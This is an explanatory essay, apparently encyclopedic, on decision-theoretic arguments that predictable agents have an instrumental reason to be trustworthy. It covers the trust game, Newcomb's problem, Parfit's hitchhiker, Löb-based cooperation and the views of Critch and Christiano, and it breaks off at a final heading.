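# Löb's theorem, being modelled by future agents, and the instrumental case for trustworthiness

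## The trust problem, and the argument in five steps

The instrumental case for trustworthiness is an argument in decision theory that an agent whom others can predict has a reason, whatever its goals, to honour the trust they place in it, even when betrayal would gain it more and go unpunished. The argument has two parts. The first grew out of Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of what someone will choose. On this view, a choice has some of its effects before the chooser acts, through other agents' models of the chooser. The second part uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, to deal with agents who each wait for the other to cooperate.

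Standard game theory points the other way, and a small example shows why.

### A loan that nobody can enforce

A lender has 100. She can keep it or lend it to a borrower whose project will turn it into 300. If she lends it, the borrower later either returns 150 and keeps 150, or keeps all 300. If she keeps it, he gets nothing. No court will enforce the debt, the two will never deal with each other again, and no third party will learn what happened.

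| | Lender ends with | Borrower ends with |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 100 | 0 |
| Loan, and he returns 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Loan, and he keeps everything | 0 | 300 |

Once the borrower has the 300, the lender has no further move. He can return 150 and keep 150, or keep all 300, so if he cares only about money, he keeps everything. The lender can follow this reasoning too. She sees that lending would leave her with 0 and refusing would leave her with 100, so she refuses. She ends up with 100 and he ends up with 0, when each could have had 150. His freedom to betray her has cost her 50 and him 150.

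Game theorists call this way of reasoning backward induction, because you work out the last move first, then the one before it. Long before game theory, David Hume described the same difficulty in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither will work first because he cannot count on the other to help in return, so both lose their harvests. The loan is a simple case of what economists call the trust game, in which one player passes money to another, the sum is tripled, and the second player decides how much to send back.

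The borrower would sign an enforceable contract before the loan, since he prefers 150 to 0, but he would want to cancel it afterwards. He has no contract, so he needs another way to assure the lender that he will repay, and she need not be certain. If she cares only about her expected money, she will lend as soon as she puts the chance of repayment above two thirds, because two thirds of 150 is 100.

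People do lend and repay in such games. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, designed an experiment to exclude other obvious explanations (reputation in later rounds, contracts and the threat of punishment) and concluded that reciprocity is a basic element of human behaviour. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, quote a survey by the economist Colin Camerer that put lenders' return to trust at around zero. These laboratory results don't show whether a borrower who wanted only the money would have a reason to return any of it.

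### What the argument means by trustworthy

A *trustworthy disposition* is a settled policy of honouring trust once someone has given it, even when betrayal would benefit the agent more at that moment. A borrower who repays only when repaying is the better deal has no such disposition. An *instrumental reason* is a reason that rests only on the agent's existing goals, whatever they are, and not on moral concern. The claim that the borrower has an instrumental reason to be trustworthy is therefore strong, because it is meant to hold even for a borrower who has no feeling for the lender.

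*Modelling* an agent means forming a representation of it, by record, inference, simulation or proof, and using that representation to predict what it does. The lender models the borrower when she reads his accounts, and also when she tries to imagine what he would do with 300 in hand. In *mutual prediction*, each agent's choice depends on a prediction of the other's choice. The loan is not a case of mutual prediction, because the borrower moves last and has nothing left to predict.

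A trustworthy disposition is different from a good reputation. A reputation is what other people believe about someone, and it depends on what they can find out. In the loan above, news of a default cannot spread, so concern for his reputation gives the borrower no reason to repay. In *Deserving Trust, II* (2016), the researcher Andrew Critch separates the two by asking himself a question when someone who trusted him is no longer looking: would they have trusted him in the first place if they had imagined this very moment beforehand? To deserve trust, in his sense, is to act so that the answer is yes.

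Altruism is a different explanation because it changes the payoffs. Suppose the borrower values each unit in the lender's hands *w* times as much as a unit in his own. Repaying is then worth 150 + 150*w* to him and keeping everything is worth 300, so he repays only if *w* is greater than 1, meaning he cares more about her money than his own. Perhaps that is why economists who try to explain repayment often consider motives other than plain generosity, such as the "warm glow" of having been kind, which Ashraf et al. list. A warm glow worth more than 150 to the borrower would be enough to make him repay, but he would then feel no temptation to keep the money, and the instrumental argument is meant for a borrower who is tempted.

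Repeated lending also gives the borrower a reason to repay, even if he has no disposition to do so. Suppose the lender keeps lending as long as the borrower repays and stops for good after one default, and let *q* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Repaying every time brings the borrower 150/(1 − *q*) on average, while defaulting brings him 300 once, so repaying is better whenever *q* is above one half. John Nash saw the general point in the early 1950s, in comments on the first experiment with repeated play, and he also saw that it depends on the end being uncertain. If both parties know which round is the last, the borrower defaults in it, as he would on a single loan, because he has no future loans to lose. The lender therefore refuses that loan, which removes the borrower's reason to repay in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out lending in every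 earlier round.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and three rules of choice

In the loan, only the lender has to trust and only the borrower can betray. Much of the literature uses the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players have to trust and both can betray. Each player separately chooses, once, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
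|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore dominates cooperation, meaning that it is better whatever the other player does. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, when each could have had 2 if both had cooperated. Any payoffs ranked in the same order create the same dilemma.

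Decision theorists disagree about what a player should do when the other player reasons exactly as she does. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) opens with this case, a dilemma between psychological twins in separate rooms. Three theories of rational choice do not all recommend the same choice in it.

*Causal decision theory* is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. One twin's move cannot affect the other's, so a causal decision theorist treats her twin's move as fixed but unknown. Defecting is better for her whichever move her twin makes, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets 1.

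*Evidential decision theory* is the rule of choosing the act that, if the agent supposes she does it, should lead her to expect the best outcome. If a twin learned that she had cooperated, she would learn that her counterpart had too, so she cooperates and each gets 2. The standard complaint is that people who follow the rule also choose acts that indicate a good outcome but do nothing to bring it about. Suppose smoking is harmless but more common among people with a lesion that causes both cancer and a taste for tobacco. An evidential decision theorist who enjoys smoking would quit to avoid evidence that she has the lesion, even though quitting doesn't change whether she has it.

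Under *functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is computed, including in predictions. Two working calculators will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other to do so. A functional decision theorist thinks of herself and her twin in the same way, so she cooperates, expecting the same reasoning to reach the same conclusion in both rooms. She also smokes, because the lesion does not compute her decision. The theory's weak point, as its proponents admit, is that an agent must ask what would follow if a fixed mathematical function had a different output, and nobody has a satisfactory account of such questions. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) adds that no one can yet explain,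 even in principle, how an agent would find out the dependencies it needs to know.

The theories divide differently over the loan. A causal decision theorist with 300 in her account keeps it all. So does an evidential one, because she already knows that the lender lent, and repaying would give her no further evidence of that. A functional decision theorist repays, provided that the lender based its decision on a good enough prediction of her. She compares being a borrower who repays, and so gets the loan and ends with 150, with being one who would keep everything, and so never gets the loan. MacDermott and colleagues trace such verdicts to one feature of the theory, that agents assess whole policies without taking into account what they have already seen. They point out that a causal theory could adopt the same feature. Someone could then accept that the borrower should repay and still doubt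 functional decision theory's claims about functions and their outputs.

### The argument

In the mouth of the borrower, or of any agent in his position, the case for trustworthiness runs as follows.

1. Other agents will model me and treat me accordingly.
2. Their models depend on how I would really act, and not only on how I appear.
3. Their treatment of me matters to my goals.
4. They treat the trustworthy better.
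5. I cannot keep the benefit while planning to betray.

Therefore I have an instrumental reason to be trustworthy.

The core of this argument appears, less formally, in Critch's *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem* (2016). Critch suggests that whoever offers someone a great opportunity, hoping they will not exploit it, had some chance beforehand to understand them and predict what they would do. Each of the five steps can fail separately, so we need to look at what each one requires.

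Step 1 is a claim about the people the agent will meet. It fails for a lender who lends to every applicant or decides by coin toss, because her decision doesn't depend on anything about the borrower.

Step 2 requires that a borrower who was going to default would have produced a different forecast. A correlation between the lender's opinion and the borrower's conduct is not enough. If she lends by postcode, and people from his postcode mostly repay, her forecast may be quite accurate on average. But it would have been the same if he had been going to cheat her, so he loses nothing by keeping the money. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same distinction between a predictor, who represents the agent's reasoning, and a lesion, which is only correlated with it. People meet the requirement to varying degrees. The philosopher David Gauthier called an agent transparent if its intentions are completely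 visible to others. Nobody thinks human beings are transparent, but we guess one another's conduct often enough for "translucent" to be a fair description.

The third step is simple in the example, where getting the loan is worth 150 to the borrower and going without it is worth 0. The step would be weaker if the borrower had savings. The argument is supposed to work for any goals, so it relies on other agents controlling something useful for those goals, and money is a convenient example.

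Step 4 holds in the loan because the lender profits from borrowers who repay. There is some experimental evidence of a similar effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it doesn't support step 2. In work by Orbell and Dawes, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players could decline to play. People inclined to cooperate earned more than they did when play was compulsory, people inclined to defect generally earned less, and under some conditions cooperators earned more than defectors. According to Orbell and Dawes, players who expected cooperation were extrapolating from their own inclinations and had not discerned the other player's character. Cooperators did well because they were more willing to play, not because anyone had modelled them accurately.

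Step 5 blocks the plan of being sincerely reliable until the money arrives and then reconsidering. The plan works if the lender's model covers only the borrower's present intentions. If the model also covers what he would do on reconsidering, she foresees his change of mind and never lends him the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contains a sceptical question about this step: why should anyone expect an agent to carry out an intention, however visible, if there is a benefit in ignoring it? Peter Danielson, who wrote computer programs to play the game, offered one reply. He treated a strategy as the algorithm that makes a player the kind of player it is, so the player could not later set it aside. It is an open question whether a human borrower is enough like a program for that reply to help him, and a causal decision theorist will press it. Such a theorist can grant that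 becoming trustworthy before the loan would have been worthwhile, had there been a way to do it, but deny that this gives the borrower any reason to repay now.

The conclusion is that there is *a* reason to be trustworthy, which other reasons can outweigh. Critch says the strength of this reason depends on how valuable the opportunity was and how well the person who gave it understood whom they were trusting. A small favour from a near stranger therefore provides only a very weak reason.

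### When each waits for the other

So far, we have treated the other agent as a predictor who forms a forecast and acts on it. The lender can do this because the borrower moves last, so she only has to predict what the borrower would do with 300. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no last mover. Suppose both players accept the argument and intend to honour trust, but each will cooperate only with a player who cooperates back. Row has to predict what Column will do, which depends on what Column expects Row to do, which depends on what Column thinks Row expects of him, and so on without end.

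The trouble becomes concrete if each player decides by simulating the other. Row runs a copy of Column to see what he does. To decide, that copy runs a copy of Row, who runs another copy of Column, and so on. No copy ever reaches a decision, so neither does Row. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) identifies this infinite regress as the reason that simulating the opponent, though it seems natural, fails when both players try it.

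Skipping the computation and looking for a pair of choices consistent with both players' policies doesn't help either. If each player's policy is to do whatever the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent, and the policies don't determine which occurs. If one player copies and the other does the opposite, no pair of choices is consistent. Nigel Howard, an early student of such conditional strategies, addressed this by arranging them in levels, so that a player's strategy could respond only to strategies from the level below. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. But one player has to take the higher level and the other the lower, and they have no evident way to agree on who takes which.

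Anatol Rapoport proposed a way around the regress in the 1960s. He argued that two fully rational players who know each other to be rational must reach the same answer, as two good students do when given the same sum. Each can then reason that they will either both get 2 or both get 1, and so cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this superrationality. It requires the players to be alike in the relevant way and to know it, and even then many decision theorists reject the inference. A cautious player could choose to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. That is safe, but it excludes well-disposed strangers who express their reasoning differently.

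Barasz and colleagues propose using Löb's theorem to end the regress between players who are not copies. Instead of simulating the other player, each player looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. The theorem states that if a formal system proves "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true", then it proves *x* itself. Here *x* is "both players cooperate". If *x* is provable, each player finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. This seemingly circular dependence is the premise that the theorem requires.

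## Trust given before the act: Newcomb's problem and Critch's argument

Step 5 of the argument is that a borrower cannot keep the benefit of being trusted while planning to betray. The step looks weakest once the 300 is in the borrower's account, because nothing he does then can stop the loan, and repaying will cost him 150. Decision theorists have argued about this kind of situation since 1969, when the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb.

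### Newcomb's problem

A chooser faces two boxes. Box B holds 1,000 dollars. Box A holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing, and she cannot see which. She may take A alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The day before, a predictor with an excellent record studied her and predicted her choice. He put the million in A if he expected her to take A alone, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

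| | He expected A alone | He expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes A alone | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| She takes both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

A causal decision theorist takes both. The predictor has already acted, so she treats the contents of A as fixed, and taking both leaves her 1,000 better off whether or not A contains the million. An evidential decision theorist takes A alone, because learning that she had done so would lead her to expect a million in it. A functional decision theorist also takes A alone. She reasons that the predictor could forecast her choice only by working out, in some form, what her decision procedure would recommend, so settling its output also settles his forecast.

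Philosophers remain divided on Newcomb's problem. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31% of respondents favoured two-boxing and 21% favoured one-boxing. Most of the others were undecided or said they did not know the problem well enough.

Unlike this chooser, the borrower can see that he has been trusted, so Critch moves to a version with glass boxes in *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*. The chooser sees a million in A and 1,000 in B. A causal decision theorist still takes both. An evidential decision theorist now takes both too, because she can already see the million and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. A functional decision theorist still takes only A, because if her procedure were to take both boxes when she saw a million, an accurate predictor would have left A empty.

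A full policy for this game must also cover what the chooser does if she sees that A is empty, which gives four possibilities.

| If A is full | If A is empty | Forecasts that would come true | She ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes A alone | Takes A alone | Only "A alone" | 1,000,000 |
| Takes A alone | Takes both | Either | 1,000,000 or 1,000 |
| Takes both | Takes both | Only "both" | 1,000 |
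| Takes both | Takes A alone | Neither | No accurate predictor will play |

A chooser can be sure of the million only if she would take A alone even when it is empty. Critch compares her to someone who is trustworthy even towards people who do not trust her. A trustworthy disposition does not require this much, since it concerns only trust that someone has actually given. The borrower is closer to a chooser who takes A alone if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. An accurate predictor could fill A or leave it empty and be right either way, so this chooser's policy does not determine which he does. In the loan, the lender's own interest determines whether the money is lent.

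### Parfit's hitchhiker

A case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure without the boxes. A man is dying of thirst in a desert when a driver stops. The driver cares only about money and is very good at reading faces. He will take the man to town for 1,000 dollars, but the man has no cash and could pay only by withdrawing money after they arrive.

If the hitchhiker follows causal decision theory, he knows that he will have no reason to pay once he is in town. He promises anyway, but the driver sees that he is lying and leaves him to die. An evidential decision theorist does no better, because in town he would already know that he had survived, and so would have no reason to pay. He fails at the glass boxes for the same reason. A functional decision theorist would pay, so he gets the ride. If he values his life at 1,000,000, the payoffs match those of the glass boxes.

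Defenders and critics of functional decision theory disagree about what the man at the cash machine should imagine when he considers walking away without paying. Defenders say he should imagine dying in the desert. If the driver read him correctly, the driver would have left him there had he been someone who would walk away, so he could never have both reached town and kept his money. Critics reply that he is already in town, and keeping his money will not put him back in the desert.

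### Critch's argument, line by line

Critch argues for the same conclusion in a way that a causal decision theorist might be able to accept. He begins with step 1 of the argument, that someone who decides to trust you has first modelled you. In *Deserving Trust, II* he adds that people who know you can imagine you in a situation before you get into it. Your character therefore governs what you do in their imaginations as well as in reality, though its effect in their imaginations is weaker and noisier.

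The next claim is that the model runs your decision procedure. This is plausible for Critch's predictor, who scanned the chooser's brain, but for human lenders it is the most doubtful step in the argument. A lender who looks only at a credit record has a model of the borrower, but that model doesn't reproduce any of his reasoning. A lender who asks herself what he would think with 300 in his hand comes closer to running his decision procedure, since she has to reproduce some of his reasoning to answer. Most real judgements of character probably mix the two methods.

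Critch infers from these claims that when you face the chance to betray, you cannot tell whether your decision procedure is running in you or in the earlier model. A good model of the chooser must include the sight of a million dollars behind glass. If it also included some sign that it was only a model, the modelled chooser could behave well just because of that sign, and the forecast would not show what the real chooser would do.

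The rest follows by ordinary causal reasoning. If the procedure is running in the model, leaving the 1,000 causes the predictor to put the million in the box. If it is running in the real chooser, leaving the 1,000 costs her 1,000. Critch argues that the case for two-boxing goes wrong by treating the chooser as certain that she is standing in front of real boxes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, find earlier versions of this idea in work by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2005 and by Radford Neal in 2006.

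In the loan example, the borrower who has the money and wonders why he should return it may be the one the lender is imagining as she decides whether to lend. If he is, and he decides to keep the money, she does not lend it.

### A predictor who is perfect one time in ten

Some people accept all this for an infallible predictor but reject it if he can make mistakes. When they see a million in the box, they conclude that he has made an error and take both boxes. Critch answers with a much weaker predictor, who is perfect 10% of the time, whatever the chooser does, and guesses at random the other 90%. Suppose he guesses by tossing a fair coin. The table compares a chooser who takes only A, whatever she sees, with one who always takes both.

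| | Chance of a million in A | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes A alone | 55% | 550,000 |
| Always takes both | 45% | 451,000 |

Both choosers get the million through a coin toss 45% of the time. The one-boxer also gets it in the 10% of cases where the predictor is perfect, while the two-boxer collects an extra 1,000 every time. One-boxing therefore earns 99,000 more on average (10% of 1,000,000, less 1,000). Taking both boxes earns 1,000 more in the nine cases out of ten where the predictor relies on the coin, but 999,000 less in the tenth.

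This result depends on the temptation being small. If box B held more than 100,000, the two-boxer would do better on average against this predictor. The loan is a much harder case than Critch's, because defaulting gains the borrower an extra 150, as much as the loan is worth to him if he repays. Against a lender who was perfect one time in ten and otherwise tossed a coin, a borrower who repaid would average 82.5 and one who defaulted would average 135. Critch's example shows that an agent can have reason to be trustworthy even when the predictor is poor, but only if the opportunity is worth many times what betrayal would add.

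### The odds of being the real chooser

Critch says in passing that the chooser should think it 50% likely that she is real. He takes the figure from a blog post by Jessica Taylor and Ryan Carey and says their result echoes one Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997.

Piccione and Rubinstein studied agents with faulty memories. Their best-known example is an absent-minded driver who passes two identical exits and, on reaching one, cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. He can choose a policy before he sets out, or he can reason on the road about where he might be and what his next turn will cause. As Cooper and colleagues restate the result, a causal reasoner on the road would always be content to follow the best policy chosen in advance, provided that his credence in being at each point is proportional to the number of times he should expect to be there.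 A chooser who may be in a model is in a similar position, and the model and the real room correspond to the two exits. Taylor's version of the result covers Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs a copy of the chooser.

If it is certain that the predictor runs one exact copy of the chooser, the chooser should expect to be in the model once and in the real room once, which gives the 50% chance of being in the model. Cooper and colleagues calculate that taking A alone then causes a gain of 1,000,000 half the time and a loss of 1,000 the other half. It is therefore better by 499,500 on average, so a causal decision theorist with these beliefs takes one box.

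The figure does not hold in general, however. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and on tails simulates the chooser and does what the simulation indicates. He is right 75% of the time, and one-boxers average 750,000 against 251,000 for two-boxers. Cooper and colleagues give two answers to how likely the chooser is to be the simulation. These match the two sides of a long dispute about Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a woman who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and cannot remember any earlier waking. If the chooser reasons that she would have faced the boxes whichever way the coin fell, she keeps heads and tails at one half each, divides the half for tails equally between being the simulation and being in the real room, and gets one quarter. If she counts expected copies, as Piccione and Rubinstein's result requires, she gets one third.

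For Critch's weaker predictor, with box A opaque again, the same two methods put the chooser's chance of being the model at one twentieth and one eleventh. With 1,000 in box B the difference does not matter, because a causal reasoner should take A alone as long as that chance is above 1 in 1,001. If B holds 80,000, one-boxers still do better by 20,000 on average, but the two methods lead to different choices. A chooser who counts copies compares 1,000,000 at one eleventh (about 90,900) with 80,000 at ten elevenths (about 72,700) and takes A alone. A chooser who uses the other method compares 50,000 with 76,000 and takes both boxes. So Critch's reasoning reliably favours the policy she would have chosen in advance only if she counts copies, which is one side of an unresolved dispute about probability.

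The chooser's exact credence that she is simulated matters less than it seems. Cooper and colleagues point out that anyone can redescribe a predictor who runs one simulation as one who runs two and ignores the first. Doing so raises that credence and lowers the effect of each simulated choice to match, so the same policies pass the test.

A more serious limit is that worse policies may also pass the test, though the best one always does. Suppose the absent-minded driver gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for driving past both. His best policy is never to leave. But if he expects always to leave, he will think he must be at the first exit, and that driving on would only bring him to the second, where he would leave and get 0. So he leaves, as he expected to, and the policy of always leaving passes the test. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, the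 worst policy passes.

Those results assume exact copies, and no lender has an exact copy of a borrower. Cooper and colleagues extend the results to looser kinds of dependence. Their method still works if the other party's behaviour changes smoothly as the agent's policy changes, but they show that it is unreliable if the behaviour jumps, as it would for a lender who refused everyone with more than a 1% chance of defaulting. For some problems with jumps, no reasonable way of assigning these credences leads a causal reasoner to the best policy.

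### Fixed boxes and rewards for irrationality

Two-boxers reply that the contents of the boxes are already fixed. A friend who could see into both and wanted the chooser to be rich would tell her to take both, whatever was there, so she knows the advice without having to ask.

Critch replies that the friend's advice assumes the chooser is in the real room. If she is in the predictor's model instead, the predictor has not yet filled the box, and following the advice would cost her the million. This answers the two-boxer as long as the chooser is unsure where she is. If she were certain she was in the real room, Critch's argument would give her no reason to take only one box, and she would need functional decision theory or something like it to justify doing so.

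One-boxers ask why two-boxers end up so much poorer. Two-boxers answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. In their view, one-boxers are offered 1,000,000 or 1,001,000 and foolishly take the smaller sum, while two-boxers are offered nothing or 1,000 and sensibly take the 1,000. If a billionaire paid people to believe that Paris is in Ohio, the payment might make the belief worth acquiring, but it wouldn't make it true.

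The billionaire is an imperfect comparison for the predictor, because he pays for a particular mistake, while the predictor pays for a particular choice, whatever the reasoning behind it. The predictor would reward a chooser who took A alone because she disliked the colour of box B. The comparison fits the lender even less well, since she refuses defaulters because lending to them would cost her 100. In the dilemma between psychological twins, nobody is handing out prizes, yet two causal decision theorists still end up with 1 each instead of 2. These cases don't prove that repaying is rational, since the two-boxer can still insist that defaulters are making the best of a bad position, but they do show that the problem doesn't depend on a predictor with perverse tastes.

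### What the chooser knows, and what the model wants

The chooser cannot escape the forecast by reasoning that she is conscious, that the predictor's model of her probably is not, and that she therefore knows which of them she is. Critch asks what would happen if she used her consciousness in deciding, without claiming that the model is conscious. Suppose her rule is to take both boxes if she is conscious and A alone if she is not. The predictor is trying to forecast what she will do in the real room, where she is conscious, so an accurate model has to take both boxes too.

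This is a good reply, but it changes what Critch is claiming. The woman at the boxes may know that she is real, even though her way of choosing can't use that knowledge. A causal decision theorist can say that he is advising the woman, who knows where she is, and not her decision procedure. To answer him, Critch has to identify the chooser with her procedure wherever it runs, which means accepting most of functional decision theory. Cooper and colleagues describe a remaining difference. On the simulation view, the agent influences either her own act or the prediction, depending on where she is, while on views such as functional decision theory she influences both at once. They also mention a halfway position, on which an agent should treat anything that is sure to act exactly as she does, conscious or not, as if it were a copy of her.

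Another objection is that the argument for one-boxing depends on what the model wants. The argument fails if the chooser cares only about what she herself receives and the predictor switches off the model once it has chosen. If she is the model, she gets nothing whatever she does. If she is real, she gets 1,000 more by taking both boxes. If she is equally likely to be either, taking both is better for her by 500 on average.

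Critch answers that a modelled chooser should care about how much the real one gets, because people whose copies care about each other do better. That may be a good reason to acquire such a concern, but an instrumental reason has to depend on goals the agent already has. The objection fails when those goals concern the state of the world. If a borrower wants the money to build a school in his village, an accurate model of him has the same goal, and it can help get the school built by repaying in the lender's imagination. The objection does succeed against a borrower whose only aim is that he, the one now deliberating, should be rich, because the uncertainty Critch appeals to gives that borrower no reason to repay.

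The same objection limits how far uncertainty can justify cooperation in the twin dilemma. Even if a selfish player cannot tell which twin she is, she gets more for herself by defecting in either case.

### Rational dispositions and rational acts

To a causal decision theorist, a disposition can be worth acquiring even if the act it leads to is not worth doing. A drug that made the borrower unable to default would be worth taking before the lender decides, although repaying would still only make him poorer. The hitchhiker should take the same drug if the driver will wait.

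On this view, the strength of the case for trustworthiness depends on when the modelling took place. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor who bases his forecast on the chooser's DNA at birth. No commitment she makes as an adult can affect that forecast, so a causal decision theorist who plans ahead at any time after her birth still plans to take both boxes.

The same holds for trust. Suppose a causal decision theorist resolves on Monday to honour the trust of anyone whose opinion of him his resolution might affect. A lender who studies him on Tuesday can rely on him. But his resolution doesn't cover an old friend who made up her mind about him years ago and lends on Wednesday without reconsidering, because nothing he did on Monday could have changed her opinion. This disposition is useful, but it isn't quite trustworthiness, since it leaves out the people who have trusted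 him longest. Under functional decision theory, it matters whether the friend's judgement depended on how he decides, not when she made it.

Step 5 is therefore better supported as a claim about results than as a claim about reasons. If lenders model the borrower well, including any later change of mind, he will not get the loan if he plans to default, and causal decision theorists agree. Whether he has a reason to repay once he has the money depends on whether he should judge the act by what it causes from then on or by the policy it belongs to. The uncertainty Critch describes narrows the gap between results and reasons for borrowers who cannot rule out being the lender's model and whose goals that model shares.

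### Christiano on integrity

Paul Christiano's defence of similar behaviour relies less on any one theory of choice. In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), he proposes one change for people who judge acts entirely by their consequences. When they consider an act, they should pretend that choosing it causes everyone to know that they are the kind of person who would choose it. A borrower who thinks of defaulting then has to reason as if the lender had known he would. She would not have lent to him and he would have nothing, so he repays.

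Christiano defends the pretence as a good approximation to the combined effect of several ordinary influences, though he knows that choices don't magically affect the past. People's expectations of someone come entirely from their past dealings with him and with people like him, his reputation, their reasoning about what he might do, and their reading of his face and manner. Christiano thinks nearly all of these influences give a person reason to behave well. Some of the reasons are plainly causal, since cheating someone today changes what she expects tomorrow. Others, such as the correlation between a person's choices and those of similar people, count only for someone who rejects causal decision theory.

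He also argues that a small chance of discovery gives a cheat limited protection, because people may punish the less visible offence more heavily. To deter an offence with a 5% chance of detection, they need a penalty ten times as large as for one with a 50% chance. A penalty of 1,000 at 5% and a penalty of 100 at 50% both give an expected penalty of 50. People may also punish cheating in near-secrecy more heavily because they regard it as better evidence of someone's real character.

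These considerations make Christiano's case broader than Critch's, and probably stronger in everyday life, where some of the channels are nearly always open. They add little in the loan example that opened the instrumental argument, because it excludes future dealings and the spread of news. That leaves only the lender's reasoning about the borrower and her reading of his character, which are the channels Critch relies on.

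Integrity in Christiano's sense is also not quite a trustworthy disposition. He gives promises a lot of weight but does not treat them as absolute, and he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give away a secret. And he does not always pretend that his choices determine what others expect. If two people win a prize for naming the same number between 1 and 20, he does not suppose that choosing 17 makes the other person expect 17.

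Christiano's earlier *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (2013) comes closer to the argument about decision procedures. It describes a theory that recommends whichever act would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it. A follower considering whether to reveal a friend's secret reasons that the friend would not have confided in him if his theory recommended betrayal. The theory therefore recommends keeping the secret.

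All these arguments give the agent a calculated reason to be reliable, and other people may notice that it is calculated. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* raises this difficulty for Christiano's proposal. We trust someone who abhors lying more than someone who avoids it to protect his reputation, and we may be wary of purely instrumental integrity. If lenders respond to motives in this way, a borrower does best by coming to value repayment for its own sake, so he has an instrumental reason to stop acting on instrumental reasons. Evolution may already have made part of that change. According to *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, situations like the hitchhiker's favoured minds that could repay a benefit they had already received, even with nothing more to gain, and people with such minds experience repaying simply as something they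 should do.

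## What it means to persist in the models of later agents

The lender, the predictor and the driver in the desert all form their models before the agent acts. Executors, biographers and grandchildren form theirs afterwards, sometimes long after the agent has died. A banker may lend to a woman because he remembers how her father paid his debts. The father "lives on" in that memory in the sense that he still has effects, but the third step of the argument for trustworthiness also requires that other agents' treatment of him matter to his goals. Some people have goals that concern only their own lifetimes, so this step doesn't hold for them after they die.

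### Records, forecasts and running copies

A borrower could leave behind three different things. One is a record, such as a ledger of his repayments, from which later agents infer his character. He does not survive in the ledger, and later agents cannot benefit him there. They can only help or harm what he cared about, such as his children or the school he built.

A bank that also had his letters and diaries might build a predictive model of him, which would forecast what he would have done in situations he never faced. He does not survive in that model either, because it only represents him.

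The third possibility is a running process that shares his decision procedure. Nobody can yet make one for a human being, but anyone can save a computer program, delete it and start the saved copy later. The original may survive in the copy if survival is the continuation of memories and character, but not if it requires the same living body. The copy may have interests of its own, but serving them benefits the original only on the first view.

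| What remains | Does the agent survive in it? | Can others benefit the agent there? | Which theories give a reason to behave well now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record of the act | No | No, only what it cared about | All three, if its goals outlast it |
| A forecast from other evidence | No | No, only what it cared about | Functional, sometimes evidential |
| A running copy | Disputed | Only if it survives there | Functional, sometimes evidential or causal |

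The last column depends on what the act can cause. A default causes the entry in the ledger, so even a causal decision theorist counts that entry's consequences. The default does not affect a forecast that the bank derives from diaries he wrote years before. An evidential decision theorist may still treat his default as evidence of the character those diaries reveal, unless he already knows his character well. A functional decision theorist treats the bank's model as he would treat Newcomb's predictor if the model follows his reasoning accurately, and he treats a copy the same way. A copy gives a causal decision theorist a reason not to default only if his act changes the memories it starts with, or if he cannot rule out that he is the copy.

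### When the model comes after the act

A record made after the choice reverses the order of events in Newcomb's problem, where the prediction comes first. The borrower defaults, the default goes into the ledger, and people who read the ledger think less of him. If he wants his school to stay open after his death, and those readers will decide whether to fund it, then the lost funding is an ordinary consequence of defaulting, and he can weigh it without any unusual theory of rational choice.

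He does need a goal that outlasts him. Critch describes such a change in himself in *Deserving Trust, II*. As a teenager he tried to express everything he wanted in terms of his own experiences, and to make those experiences as rewarding as possible in total over his life. A few years later he was in love, and he wanted a little stack of rocks he had built for his partner on a beach to stay standing, though he never expected her to see it. Later agents could still advance or frustrate goals like this after his death, while nothing in a posthumous record could change the total he cared about as a teenager.

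The backward induction argument against repeated lending starts from a final round in which the borrower has nothing left to lose. That premise may be false for a dying borrower who cares about his school, in which case the argument fails at its first step. But if he cares only about money he can spend himself, the fact that someone will later read the ledger gives him no reason to repay his final loan.

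### Three last acts

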